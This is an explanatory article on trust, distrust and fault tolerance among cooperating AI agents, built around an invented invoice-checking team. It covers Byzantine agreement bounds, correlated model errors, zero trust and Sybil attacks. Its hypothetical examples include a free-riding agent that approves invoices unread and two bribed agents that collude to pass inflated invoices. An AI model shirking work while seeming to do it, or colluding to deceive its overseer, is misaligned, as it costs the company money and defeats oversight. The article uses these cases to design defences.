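# Trust and distrust between participants in collaborative AI systems

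## What trust and distrust mean between cooperating participants

A collaborative AI system is a group of participants that do together what none of them can do alone. The participants may be software agents, robots, organisations or people. Examples include a few language-model agents that divide a programming job, strangers who lend their computers to train a shared model, and a mixed fleet of transport robots in a warehouse. Each participant depends on work that it did not do and often cannot inspect. The system's designers must decide how far participants should rely on one another and what happens when one fails.

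Harald Rueß writes in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) that effective collaboration relies heavily on the assumption that "most, if not all, actors operate as expected". Most designs start from this assumption. Rueß concludes that the actors must establish a level of trust and distrust as part of the collaboration, and that the design must tolerate a certain number of actors that do not collaborate, work badly or have malicious intentions. He offers this as an engineering premise and reports no measurements to support it. He also gives no figures for "most" or "a certain number", so a designer has to supply them. The largest number of misbehaving participants that a design can tolerate is called its failure bound.

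Rueß calls such a group a federated system, an ensemble of machines and humans that provide actions to each other to reach a common goal they could not achieve alone. The members exchange information, negotiate their goals and plans, and adapt what they do to the resulting plan. In one of his scenarios, a customer designs a pair of sneakers, production sites and logistics firms bid for the steps of making and delivering them, and the winners form a production chain. Some bidders may be companies that run autonomously. A retailer would normally answer to the customer for everyone further up the chain, but this chain has no retailer, so the members have to judge each other. Rueß adds that exchanging information brings its own uncertainty. A machine with perfect sensors can still act wrongly on information from another machine.

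The following invented system is small enough to calculate with. A company receives more invoices than its staff can check, so a coordinator program assigns the checks to ten agents from four suppliers. Supplier A runs agents 1 to 4, B runs 5 to 7, C runs 8 and 9, and D runs 10. (The firms that send the invoices are called "vendors" here, to distinguish them from the agents' suppliers.) For each job, an agent receives an invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record, and returns "pay" or "hold" with a reason. The coordinator pays the supplier a fixed fee per verdict and can send the same invoice to several agents for a second opinion. For some invoices, it receives the right answer weeks later, when an auditor goes through the books or a vendor complains.

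### Trustor, trustee and task

Rueß adopts a definition of trust from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party, or trustor, is willing because it expects the other party, the trustee, to do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the trustee. Here the coordinator is the trustor, and it might rely on a trustee such as agent 3 to notice that the company has already paid an invoice.

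Trust consists of an expectation and a readiness to be exposed if the expectation is wrong. Mayer and colleagues distinguish it from cooperation and predictability. People cooperate with colleagues they do not trust, for instance because a powerful manager would punish any cheating. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who reliably "shoots the messenger" is predictable, but nobody brings him bad news. An agent that approves every invoice is also predictable, but that is not enough reason to trust it.

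A definition of trust should also include the task. The political theorist Russell Hardin described trust as a three-place relation, "A trusts B to do X", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* notes that people rarely trust anyone completely. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an expert whom a firm trusts with technical analysis but would not trust to contact an important customer. The task matters even more for agents than for people, because a program's skill at one job can be a poor guide to its skill at a similar one. Agent 3 may process typed invoices very well but fail on photographed ones. *Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) accordingly bases its computational notion of trust on an agent's capacity to deliver upcoming tasks in a specific setting, and contrasts this with trust based on reputation.

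On Hardin's "encapsulated interest" account, A can expect B to do X because B wants their relationship to continue and so has its own reasons to take A's interests into account. This fits commercial suppliers rather well. Supplier B wants to keep the contract, and the coordinator will eventually hear about wrong verdicts, so supplier B has a reason to get them right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to have them near him to daydream about. He wants the relationship to last and serves most of their interests, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. An interest in keeping the relationship also protects the trustor only against conduct the trustor would discover. In the invoice team, a supplier could deliver careful verdicts for years while copying the company's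 purchase prices and selling them, without losing the contract.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* distinguishes trust, an attitude of the trustor, from trustworthiness, a property of the trustee. A trustor can trust a trustee more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. Suppose the coordinator expects agent 6 to catch 95 of every 100 duplicate invoices and it catches 80. The coordinator trusts it too much, and some duplicates get through. If the coordinator expects 60, it trusts the agent too little and makes too little use of a good agent by sending its work out for second opinions. Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the trustee does what the trustor expects.

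Mayer and colleagues divided trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (the trustee wants to do the trustor good, apart from any profit) and integrity (the trustee keeps to principles that the trustor accepts). Each can vary independently, and each is a matter of degree. Ability applies easily to software. Integrity also applies if it means following the stated rules of the job when no one is checking. Benevolence is harder to apply because it is unclear whether an invoice-checking agent wants anything for the company. The nearest substitute is probably the attitude of the supplier who built it.

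Some philosophers would say that nobody can trust an AI agent at all. Annette Baier argued that trust can be betrayed, whereas an alarm clock that breaks only disappoints. Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to trustees whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition. Engineers need a less demanding definition, in which trust is the trustor's estimate that the trustee will do a particular thing as expected, together with readiness to rely on it. This is close to what the *Stanford Encyclopedia* calls a risk-assessment view, which critics fault for erasing the difference between trusting someone and merely relying on them. The criticism seems right about friendship, but a coordinator has no feelings to hurt, so it loses little by using this definition. Motives still matter, however, because they help to predict behaviour. An agent that errs because it cannot read a scan and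 one that errs because its owner profits from the error may have identical records this month but very different ones next month.

### Distrust and missing evidence

Distrust is an estimate, based on evidence, that a trustee will not behave as expected. Most philosophers who have written on distrust do not treat it as the bottom end of the trust scale. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, they largely accept that it is possible to neither trust nor distrust someone (Paul Faulkner dissents), although one cannot do both about the same matter. Ullmann-Margalit's *Trust, Distrust, and in Between* described a state between the two attitudes in which a person can remain.

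*As if trust* (MacKenzie and Moore, 2024) illustrates the gap between trust and distrust with an everyday example. Albert lives in rainy northern England and has a leaking roof. He finds a roofer online who has mixed reviews and wants part of a bill of several thousand pounds in advance. Albert has few reasons to trust the roofer and does not actively distrust him, but he still has to decide whether to hire him.

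The coordinator is often in Albert's position. Suppose agent 10 joined this morning and has checked nothing, while agent 7 has passed 12 of the 40 invoices that an auditor later found to be wrong. A cautious coordinator would give neither of them large invoices. But agent 10 needs some trial jobs, while someone needs to find out what is wrong with agent 7. If the coordinator stored only "trusted: no" for each, it couldn't tell which agent to try out and which to investigate. A single numerical trust score can hide this difference too.

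Not relying on someone is also different from distrusting them. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives the example of not asking a colleague for help because she is very busy. Similarly, if agent 2 has a long queue, the coordinator sends the next invoice elsewhere, and it would be a mistake to count this against agent 2 later.

According to Mayer and colleagues, a person's "propensity to trust" determines how much they trust a trustee before they have any information about them. This propensity is a stable trait that differs from person to person. A program has no upbringing to give it such a trait, so its propensity is a default value that someone set.

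### Ineffective participants, free riders and Byzantine participants

Suppose an agent answers "pay" on an invoice the company has already paid. The wrong answer looks the same whatever caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause.

The agent may be ineffective, meaning that it tries to do its part but does it badly, late or not at all. For example, agent 5 might misread the decimal comma on scanned German invoices and so fail to match the amount with the earlier payment. Neither a higher fee nor a threat to withhold the fee would make it read the scans more accurately. The coordinator can send German invoices to other agents, ask supplier B for a repair, or get a second opinion. The second opinion should come from another supplier, since agents 6 and 7 may use the same software to read scans.

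A free rider takes the benefits of the collaboration and withholds its share of the work. Agent 8 has found that most invoices are in order, so it returns "pay" without opening them. If 95 of every 100 invoices are in order, it gives the right verdict on 95 and catches none of the 5 bad ones. An honest agent that catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly holds 3 good invoices gives the right verdict on 96. On a simple count of correct answers, agent 8 scores only one point lower, and it saves nearly all the computing. Repairing agent 8 would not help, because it is not malfunctioning. The coordinator has to change the agent's incentives, for example by slipping in invoices whose errors it already knows and making the fee depend on the agent's verdicts on them.

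A Byzantine participant may behave in any way, including lying and coordinating with others. Agents 1 and 9 check every invoice carefully except those from one vendor, who has bribed the person controlling both agents. Agent 1 approves inflated amounts on that vendor's invoices, and agent 9 agrees whenever the coordinator asks it for a second opinion. Both agents have excellent records, the loss of a fee will not deter them if the bribe is larger, and a planted test invoice will not expose them unless it carries that vendor's name. It helps to combine verdicts in a way that gives the right result whatever a limited number of agents report, and to limit how much money any small group of agents can release.

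*BAR Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, by Martin, Aiyer and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, makes a similar distinction for services that span several organisations, using a cooperative backup system as its example. BAR stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational. A rational node departs from the protocol for its own benefit. In a backup system, it might store its files on other people's disks and quietly delete theirs. An altruistic node follows the protocol even when it would gain by cheating. A Byzantine node departs from the protocol for any other reason, because it is broken, misconfigured or malicious. Under this model, agent 5, with its decimal commas, and the bribed pair are all Byzantine.

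It makes sense to group ineffective participants with malicious ones, because a protocol that survives the worst that two agents can do will also survive two agents that merely cannot read. The reason to separate them is that protection against conspirators takes a lot of resources, which would be wasted on a fault that a software update would fix.

A single defence that treats free riders as Byzantine too can fail, because there may be too many of them. All four suppliers in the invoice team would presumably like to collect fees for less work. If the designer counts every agent with a selfish owner as hostile, all ten agents are hostile, and no voting rule can protect a team without honest members. However, most selfish participants will do the work if it pays better than shirking. In *BAR Games*, Clement, Napper and colleagues therefore set two separate aims for their protocols: to guarantee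 certain properties of the service to every node that is not Byzantine, and to ensure that rational nodes follow the protocol.

In practice, the coordinator does not see these labels. A hostile agent can pretend to be clumsy, and has good reason to, because it would then be repaired rather than expelled. Designers therefore have to include defences against both kinds of agent from the start, rather than wait to find out which kind they face.

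### Trust by default and zero trust

With trust by default, the coordinator accepts verdicts unless it has grounds for doubt. The design leaves a margin for failures by collecting a few extra opinions and limiting the damage one bad verdict can do. This approach is useful mainly because it lets the team get on with the work. Ten agents can check ten different invoices at once, and a new agent can contribute on its first day. The weakness is that the system depends on the margin being large enough, and it may give no sign when more agents fail than the designer allowed for.

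Zero trust is a security design that grants no access by default and checks every interaction. Agent 4 has to prove its identity with each verdict, it can open only the invoice it is reviewing, and past good behaviour earns it no extra access. Despite the name, this is not distrust in the sense above. Agent 10, which joined this morning, gets no unchecked access because no one knows anything about it, and the same rule applies to agents with spotless records. The case for zero trust is strongest where the designer cannot know what is inside the components. The checks add delay and expense at every step.

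Rueß writes that collaboration assumes most actors operate as expected, but that a design must tolerate some that do not. He adds that the security design of current decentralised systems, which contain off-the-shelf components and "software of unknown pedigree", starts with a zero-trust model. Designers then add barriers against attackers, including pervasive authentication and checks of all interactions. Rueß joins the two thoughts with the words "in particular", so he seems to regard zero trust as one way to tolerate bad actors, and as compatible with the assumption that most actors are good, even though zero trust assumes good behaviour of no one.

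The invoice team fits that reading. The coordinator can expect eight or nine of the ten agents to do honest work and still demand proof of identity with every verdict, because the expectation is a forecast and the demand is a rule about access.

They do conflict over the content of the work. Authentication proves that a verdict came from agent 4, but not that the verdict is right. To confirm that, the coordinator would have to check the invoice itself, and if it did so every time, it would have no use for the agents. It must therefore accept some answers without verifying them, which means assuming that most participants behave correctly. Allowing a margin for failures also has a weakness, which strict access control can reduce. A designer who allows for two bad agents out of ten is probably assuming that agents fail independently. But agents 1 to 4 all belong to supplier A, and if they share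 one password, a single thief can compromise all four.

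## Deciding how many participants may fail

Rueß leaves the designer to choose f, the number of bad participants to allow for. For a team of N participants, f has a mathematical upper limit that depends on what the bad participants can do. The designer also has to estimate how often more than f participants will misbehave at once. This is harder, because it depends on whether participants fail independently of one another.

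### When a bare majority is enough

Suppose the company trusts its coordinator program completely and sends an invoice to all ten agents. If every honest and competent agent returns the right verdict, a majority vote is right whenever those agents outnumber the dishonest or incompetent ones. With N agents, f of them dishonest or incompetent, that requires N ≥ 2f + 1, so ten agents can tolerate four bad ones. A dishonest agent gains nothing by sending different verdicts to different recipients, because only the coordinator uses them.

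The problem becomes harder if the company removes the coordinator to avoid depending on one program. The ten agents then keep the list of approved invoices themselves, and each releases payments from its own copy. A bad agent can tell agent 2 that an invoice is in order and agent 6 that it is not. If the copies then differ, the team may pay one invoice twice and never pay another.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, studied this problem for computer processors that send messages directly to one another. They wanted every nonfaulty processor to end up with the same list of values, one for each processor, in which the entry for each nonfaulty processor is the value it holds. The entries for faulty processors can be anything, as long as all nonfaulty processors record the same thing. Each nonfaulty processor can then apply the same rule to its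 list, such as a majority vote, and get the same result as the others.

They proved that this is possible if and only if N ≥ 3f + 1. More than two-thirds of the team must therefore be honest, not just a majority. A team of ten agents can tolerate three liars. According to a later note on the paper, people had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

### Why three participants cannot tolerate one liar

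In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the problem as a story about generals, some of them traitors, who communicate by messenger. The term "Byzantine participant" comes from this paper. They also simplified the problem to one participant announcing a value to the others, because participants can build the full list of values by each announcing a value in turn.

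The argument also works with invoices. Suppose at most one of agents 1, 5 and 8 lies. Agent 1 tells the other two its verdict on an invoice, and they tell each other what they heard. If agent 1 is honest, every honest listener must record the verdict it announced. If agent 1 is lying, agents 5 and 8 must still record the same verdict as each other.

Suppose agent 1 is honest and announces "pay" to agents 5 and 8, but agent 8 lies and tells agent 5 that it heard "hold". Agent 5 must record "pay", because agent 1 is honest.

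Suppose instead that agent 1 is honest and announces "hold" to agents 5 and 8, but agent 5 lies and tells agent 8 that it heard "pay". Agent 8 has "hold" from agent 1 and a report of "pay" from agent 5, and it must record "hold".

Now suppose agent 1 is the liar. It says "pay" to agent 5 and "hold" to agent 8, who truthfully tell each other what they heard. Agent 5 has "pay" from agent 1 and a report of "hold" from agent 8. It had the same messages when agent 8 was lying, so it records "pay" again. Agent 8 has the same messages it had when agent 5 was lying, so it records "hold". The two honest agents have recorded different verdicts, and no rule for reading the messages could have prevented it.

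Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The argument above does not rule out that a few more rounds of questions would expose the liar. Pease and colleagues rule that out in their 1980 proof. They specify what the liar says in every later round, however many there are, so that each honest participant's whole record of messages is the same as if someone else were lying.

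The limit for three agents also applies to larger teams. If a procedure let nine agents survive three liars, agents 1, 5 and 8 could use it by each simulating three of the nine. If one of them lied, at most three simulated agents would lie, so the procedure would still work and three agents could survive one liar. Because that is impossible, no such procedure exists for nine agents. Lamport and colleagues show that the same limit applies to approximate agreement, where generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

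Adding a fourth participant, agent 10, changes the outcome. Agents 5, 8 and 10 each pass on what agent 1 told them to the other two. Each then has three reports of agent 1's verdict and records the majority, or "hold" if there is none. If agent 1 is honest, at most one of the three reports is false. If agent 1 is the liar, the other three are honest, so they all have the same three reports and record the same result.

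Tolerating f liars takes f + 1 rounds, and raising f greatly increases the number of messages. In the procedure of Lamport and colleagues, a single announcement among ten agents takes 81 messages if f = 1 and 3,609 if f = 3. A designer who sets f high as a precaution therefore adds rounds and messages to every decision.

### Participants that only stop, and what signatures change

Participants that fail only by stopping never send false messages, so a single survivor is enough if every message arrives within a known time. Any participant that has not answered by then must have stopped. Many networks don't guarantee such a time limit, and Chandra and Toueg attribute the resulting difficulty to the problem of telling a crashed process from a very slow one.

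Suppose a network fault cuts agents 1 to 5 off from agents 6 to 10. Each half hears nothing from the other and may conclude that the other has stopped. If five votes were enough for a decision, one half could approve an invoice while the other rejected it. The team must therefore require enough votes that any two deciding groups share a member. If up to f of the N agents may stop, the team cannot wait for more than N − f votes. Two groups of that size share at least N − 2f members, so N must be at least 2f + 1. A team of ten can therefore tolerate four stopped agents if it requires six votes for a decision.

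If members may lie, one shared member is not enough, because it may vote "pay" in one group and "hold" in the other. The overlap must contain an honest member, so N − 2f must be larger than f, which gives N ≥ 3f + 1 again. With ten agents and f = 3, a decision takes seven votes. Any two sets of seven share at least four agents, so at least one shared agent is honest.

If each agent signs its announcements and nobody can forge a signature, agent 8 can no longer pretend that agent 1 said "hold", because it has no signed "hold" to show. If agent 1 signs "pay" for one listener and "hold" for the other, the two listeners exchange the signed messages, see that agent 1 has contradicted itself, and both default to "hold". Both papers prove that, with signatures and known message delays, honest participants can agree however many liars there are.

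The note on the 1980 paper gives a different figure, 2f + 1 with signatures, probably because it covers a different requirement. Signatures ensure that honest participants hold identical lists, but if the team then takes a majority vote over the list, most of the entries must also come from honest participants. If six of ten agents lied, the four honest ones would hold identical lists and still reach a wrong verdict.

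Signatures help much less when delays are uncertain. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) studied networks in which delays have a limit that nobody knows, or a known limit that holds only after some unknown moment. They found that a team with signatures still needs 3f + 1 participants in these networks. The overlap argument suggests this is because the team cannot wait for every vote, and a liar can sign "pay" for one group and "hold" for another before the groups have compared messages.

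| What a bad participant can do | Delays have a known limit | The limit is unknown or holds only later | Largest f for ten agents if delays are uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | any number may fail | N ≥ 2f + 1 | 4 |
| Lie, but not forge signatures | any number may fail | N ≥ 3f + 1 | 3 |
| Lie, where nobody signs | N ≥ 3f + 1 | N ≥ 3f + 1 | 3 |

If delays have no limit, no procedure that follows fixed rules can guarantee a decision, even when only one participant may stop. For agents that call language models over the internet, the column for uncertain delays seems safer to plan with, because a model may take two seconds to process one invoice and two minutes to process the next.

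### Networks with missing links

The bounds so far assume that every participant can send messages directly to every other. Dolev (1982) proved in *The Byzantine generals strike again* that in other networks, f must also be less than half the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of participants whose removal would leave some of the others unable to reach each other. If two honest agents can communicate only through 2f relays and half of the relays lie, the receiver gets one message from f relays and a different message from the other f, and cannot tell which is true.

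Ten agents with f = 3 therefore need a connectivity of at least seven, so each agent needs direct links to at least seven others. A ring of any size has a connectivity of two, so it cannot tolerate a single liar. Routing every message through one coordinator is popular because it is simple, but it gives the team a connectivity of one and works only while the coordinator is honest.

Participants that only stop or lose messages are easier to route around. Hadzilacos shows in *Connectivity requirements for Byzantine Agreement under restricted types of failures* that, with such failures and known delays, the connectivity has to exceed f rather than 2f, since one working route is enough. With signatures and known delays, Lamport and colleagues require only that honest participants can reach one another through honest participants, because a lying relay can suppress a signed message but cannot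 alter it.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, restate the conditions on team size and connectivity for language-model agents. They stress that the theorems prove a suitable procedure exists. Agents discussing a question in ordinary language are not following that procedure, and they can fail to agree even when none of them is hostile. The bounds also describe the worst case. Failure becomes possible with four liars among ten agents, but the liars still have to find lies that cause it.

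### From a failure rate to a failure bound

Ten agents can tolerate at most three Byzantine failures (f = 3), so the designer has to estimate how often four or more will fail on the same invoice. Because it is hard to predict whether a failing agent will only misread the page or also send conflicting messages, a cautious designer counts every failure against the Byzantine limit.

Suppose each agent fails on one invoice in ten, independently of the others. The probability that exactly k of N agents fail is C(N, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, where p is the failure rate and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from N. For N = 10 and p = 0.1, no agent fails on 34.9% of invoices, one fails on 38.7%, two on 19.4% and three on 5.7%. More than three fail on the remaining 1.3%, so the team would exceed its bound about 13 times in a batch of 1,000 invoices.

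Suppose that all ten agents use the same software to read scanned pages, and that it drops a digit on one invoice layout. The layout occurs on 5% of invoices, and all ten agents fail on every one of them. To keep the average failure rate at 0.1, let each agent fail independently on the remaining 95% with probability q, where 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.1. This gives q ≈ 0.053. More than three agents fail on every invoice with that layout and on about 0.1% of the others, so the team exceeds its bound on about 5.1% of invoices, four times as often as before. An auditor who checked the agents one at a time would see no difference, because each agent is still wrong on one invoice in ten.

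Adding agents is a good remedy for independent failures and almost useless against a shared flaw:

| Agents (N) | Byzantine bound (f) | More than f fail, independent failures | More than f fail, shared flaw on 5% of invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| 13 | 4 | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| 31 | 10 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

Both calculations describe accidental failures. An attacker who finds a weakness in one agent will try it on every similar agent, so the failure rate in normal work is a poor guide to how many will fail under attack. In an open system, the attacker may also pose as many participants at once (a Sybil attack), in which case N counts identities rather than separate parties. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*, therefore consider any claim to tolerate a given fraction of bad agents incomplete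 until the design defines who counts as a participant.

Agents built alike can also fail together without an outside attacker. If a third or more of the team fails, the guarantee behind N ≥ 3f + 1 no longer applies.

### Programs written separately

Engineers faced the question of whether failures are independent long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the computer runs all the versions, and a voter takes the majority result. If each version fails rarely and independently, two versions will hardly ever fail on the same input.

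Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. They gave the same specification to nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at UC Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student received fifteen sets of inputs with correct outputs for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set of tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults.

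Knight and Leveson ran the 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from that program's. Six versions never failed. Including those six, 23 versions succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases, and the other four succeeded on more than 99%.

But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On some inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed at once. If every version had failed independently on one case in a hundred, which is worse than any of them did, eight simultaneous failures would occur in only about one in 5,000 experiments of this size. Knight and Leveson, as quoted on Jack Ganssle's blog, conclude that the model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

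They think the versions failed together because some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. This mechanism differs from shared scanning software because the versions had no common code that could fail. Carefully separating the programmers did not prevent the shared failures.

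The experiment was limited to one problem, and most of the programmers were students with only a few months of work experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. Voting among three versions may well be safer than relying on one, but by much less than if the versions failed independently. The experiment does not give a correction factor for other programs.

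Some of the systems that Knight and Leveson describe do not rely on a vote. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. Two programs cannot settle a disagreement, so these systems stop when one occurs. Stopping protects against any error that the programs do not share, provided that it is safe to stop.

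### Language models that make the same mistake

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with this again. Agents that check invoices raise the same question of whether errors coincide less when suppliers A, B, C and D use different models.

Simple agreement between models is a poor measure of how often they fail together, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore counts how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. This agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and it was also higher between more accurate models. The measure treats all wrong answers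 alike, although some are closer to the truth and good models may choose those for that reason.

A tempting wrong answer can also make two unrelated models look alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this. Each model answers the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, five times, and the paper counts how often a pair gives the same wrong answer. It then compares the count with an expected rate, based partly on how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. The correction helps identify which models resemble each other, but a designer choosing f also needs the uncorrected figure, because four agents that give the same wrong answer exceed the bound whatever the reason.

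Those uncorrected figures can be very high. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The best single model was right on 90.5%, but a team that had not seen the answers would have to guess which model that was. The best model's advantage from being picked in hindsight cannot explain why the vote fell so far short of what independent errors would allow. Fifteen models that were each right 75% of the time, independently, would reach about 98% by majority vote.

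*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different companies, on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Removing questions whose answers may have leaked into the training data left the mean almost unchanged, at 0.78. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters.

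Part of the forecasting result must come from the questions rather than the models, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The comparison with humans is also loose, because the human range comes from earlier research. Even so, correlated errors limit how much a team gains from averaging its forecasts. If n forecasters have errors of equal variance and pairwise correlation r, averaging multiplies the error variance by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For three forecasters with r = 0.77, that is 0.85, about what 1.2 independent forecasters would achieve. With r = 0.2, three forecasters would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones. At r = 0.77, adding more models of the same kind would never achieve the equivalent of more than 1.3.

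### How far mixing suppliers helps

Mixing suppliers helps against faults that stay within one supplier, such as a bad software update or a stolen password. How much it helps depends on how the team divides the work. Suppose all agents from one supplier fail together, and each supplier fails on one invoice in ten, independently of the others, so each agent's failure rate is still 0.1.

The invoice team has four agents from supplier A, three from B, two from C and one from D. With f = 3, a failure at A alone exceeds the bound, and so does a failure at B together with C or D. The bound is exceeded on 11.7% of invoices, which is more often than any single agent fails. If the company moved one agent's work from A to D, the split would be three, three, two and two. No single supplier's failure would then exceed the bound, and the figure would fall to 5.2%.

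Adding suppliers does not always lower this probability further. With five suppliers running two agents each, it is 8.1%, because any two failing suppliers still cause four agents to fail and there are now more pairs that can fail. With ten suppliers running one agent each, it falls back to 1.3%. At a minimum, no supplier should run more than f agents. Recalculating the probability whenever a supplier joins or leaves is also worthwhile.

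These figures are optimistic because they assume that suppliers fail independently. The invoice team's four suppliers may all have built their agents on the same model, in which case a flaw in that model could make them fail together. The company should therefore ask each supplier which model it uses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* gives evidence that using different models is better, but also that the four most accurate models are likely to make similar errors. If the company picks weaker models for variety, it has to accept more errors from each.

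Varying something other than the model may help more. Yang and colleagues list shared prompts, evidence and models as causes of correlated behaviour. If ten agents read the same blurred scan, a better mix of models may not recover the missing digit, but one agent could work from the vendor's electronic record instead. A database search can find an earlier payment with the same invoice number without using a language model. None of the studies above measured how much such changes reduce joint failures in a team like this one, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

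Mixing models also remains useful for flagging possible errors. In the Colombian study, at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions, so all fifteen can have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. The majority was wrong on 15.7%. A company that sent every disputed invoice to a person would therefore catch most of the errors that a vote lets through, but with fifteen models there could be many disputes to review.

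The company can measure how its agents' errors combine by giving all ten the same 1,000 audited invoices and counting the cases in which more than three are wrong at once. Independent failures at a rate of 0.1 would produce about 13 such cases, and the shared flaw about 51, so a test of this size can tell them apart. The test cannot establish very small risks, because even if no such case occurred, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Butler and Finelli make the same point in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* about separately written programs in life-critical systems, where the required failure rates are so low that no experiment can justify assuming independence.

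## Admitting participants and setting their starting trust

A failure bound limits how many of N participants may misbehave, so it is useful only if the designer can count the participants. The invoice company can count them while it has contracts with four suppliers and knows which agents each one runs. If it opens the team to any supplier that registers online, a fraudster could register five agents under five company names. With ten honest agents, that makes a team of fifteen, which can tolerate only four Byzantine participants, so the fraudster already exceeds the bound. With eleven agents, the fraudster would outnumber the honest agents and win every majority vote.

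In a Sybil attack, one fraudster poses as many participants. Adding honest agents is a weak defence because the fraudster can add more false identities, without needing a separate agent behind each one.

### How one party passes for several

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether a computer can tell that two strangers on a network are different parties. His model favors the defender because every message arrives within a known time and nobody can forge a signature. A computer can rely on a trusted agency to identify the strangers, test them itself, or accept those vouched for by parties it has already admitted. Douceur proved four results about systems without such an agency.

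The coordinator could test applicants by giving each one a task that uses up its resources. Douceur's example is a puzzle based on a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable string of bits. The coordinator sends a random number, and the applicant must find text to put before and after it so that the hash of the whole ends in n zeros. The applicant can find this text only by guessing, and each additional zero doubles the expected work. The coordinator can check the answer with one calculation.

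If a coordinator uses computing puzzles to limit each applicant to one name, the puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest applicant. An applicant with fifty times that computing power can therefore solve fifty puzzles and receive fifty names. The coordinator must also test everyone at the same moment, or one machine can solve a puzzle for one name today and for another tomorrow. A team that admits applicants as they arrive cannot test them all at once. The coordinator could instead ask applicants to store a large file and keep requesting random excerpts from it, but the file would fill most of an honest applicant's disk for as long as the test lasts.

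Vouching has similar problems. If three members can vouch for a new one, three conspirators can admit any number of invented members. Even a lone attacker with minimal computing power can gain extra names if members test applicants at different times. With nine honest members, he can get three names admitted by presenting a different one to each group of three. If every attacker did this, a design that tolerates just under a third of names being bad would tolerate just under a ninth of the actual parties being bad.

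Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under conditions that no large system can meet. He defined authority broadly enough to include the organisation that allocates internet addresses, since a storage system that names each machine after its address depends on that organisation. He warned that a planned change to internet addressing would weaken one such system. Many later researchers accepted his conclusion. About half of the 90 papers covered in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* either recommend certification or state the problem without solving it.

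The proofs show that an attacker can obtain extra names, but not that he profits from doing so. Designers who do without an authority therefore usually try to require more resources for each name than an attacker can gain from it.

### Choosing what to count

The company can give a vote to each name, each verified organisation, each unit of computation or each euro on deposit. The failure bound then applies to whichever of these the company counts.

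Counting names is safe only if something else limits how many names a party can get. The company could count organisations instead, checking each supplier's registration papers and giving it one vote, however many agents it runs. The present team would then have four votes and could tolerate one Byzantine supplier. Supplier A's four agents would share one vote because they were never independent of each other. A fraudster can still set up shell companies, so the company should also check who owns each supplier.

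Weighting votes by computing power is natural when participants also contribute computation, as in an open training run. The bound then limits the attacker's share of the total computing power, but he can rent more. Votes can instead be weighted by a money deposit, which a participant can lose for cheating, although this gives rich suppliers more votes. More computing power or a larger deposit doesn't make an agent better at reading invoices, so weighting votes by either protects against invented participants but doesn't measure the accuracy of real ones.

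### Why honest newcomers pay for returning offenders

Even if each party has only one name at a time, a supplier that the company expels can return under a different one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved on to other groups, and when last heard from she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

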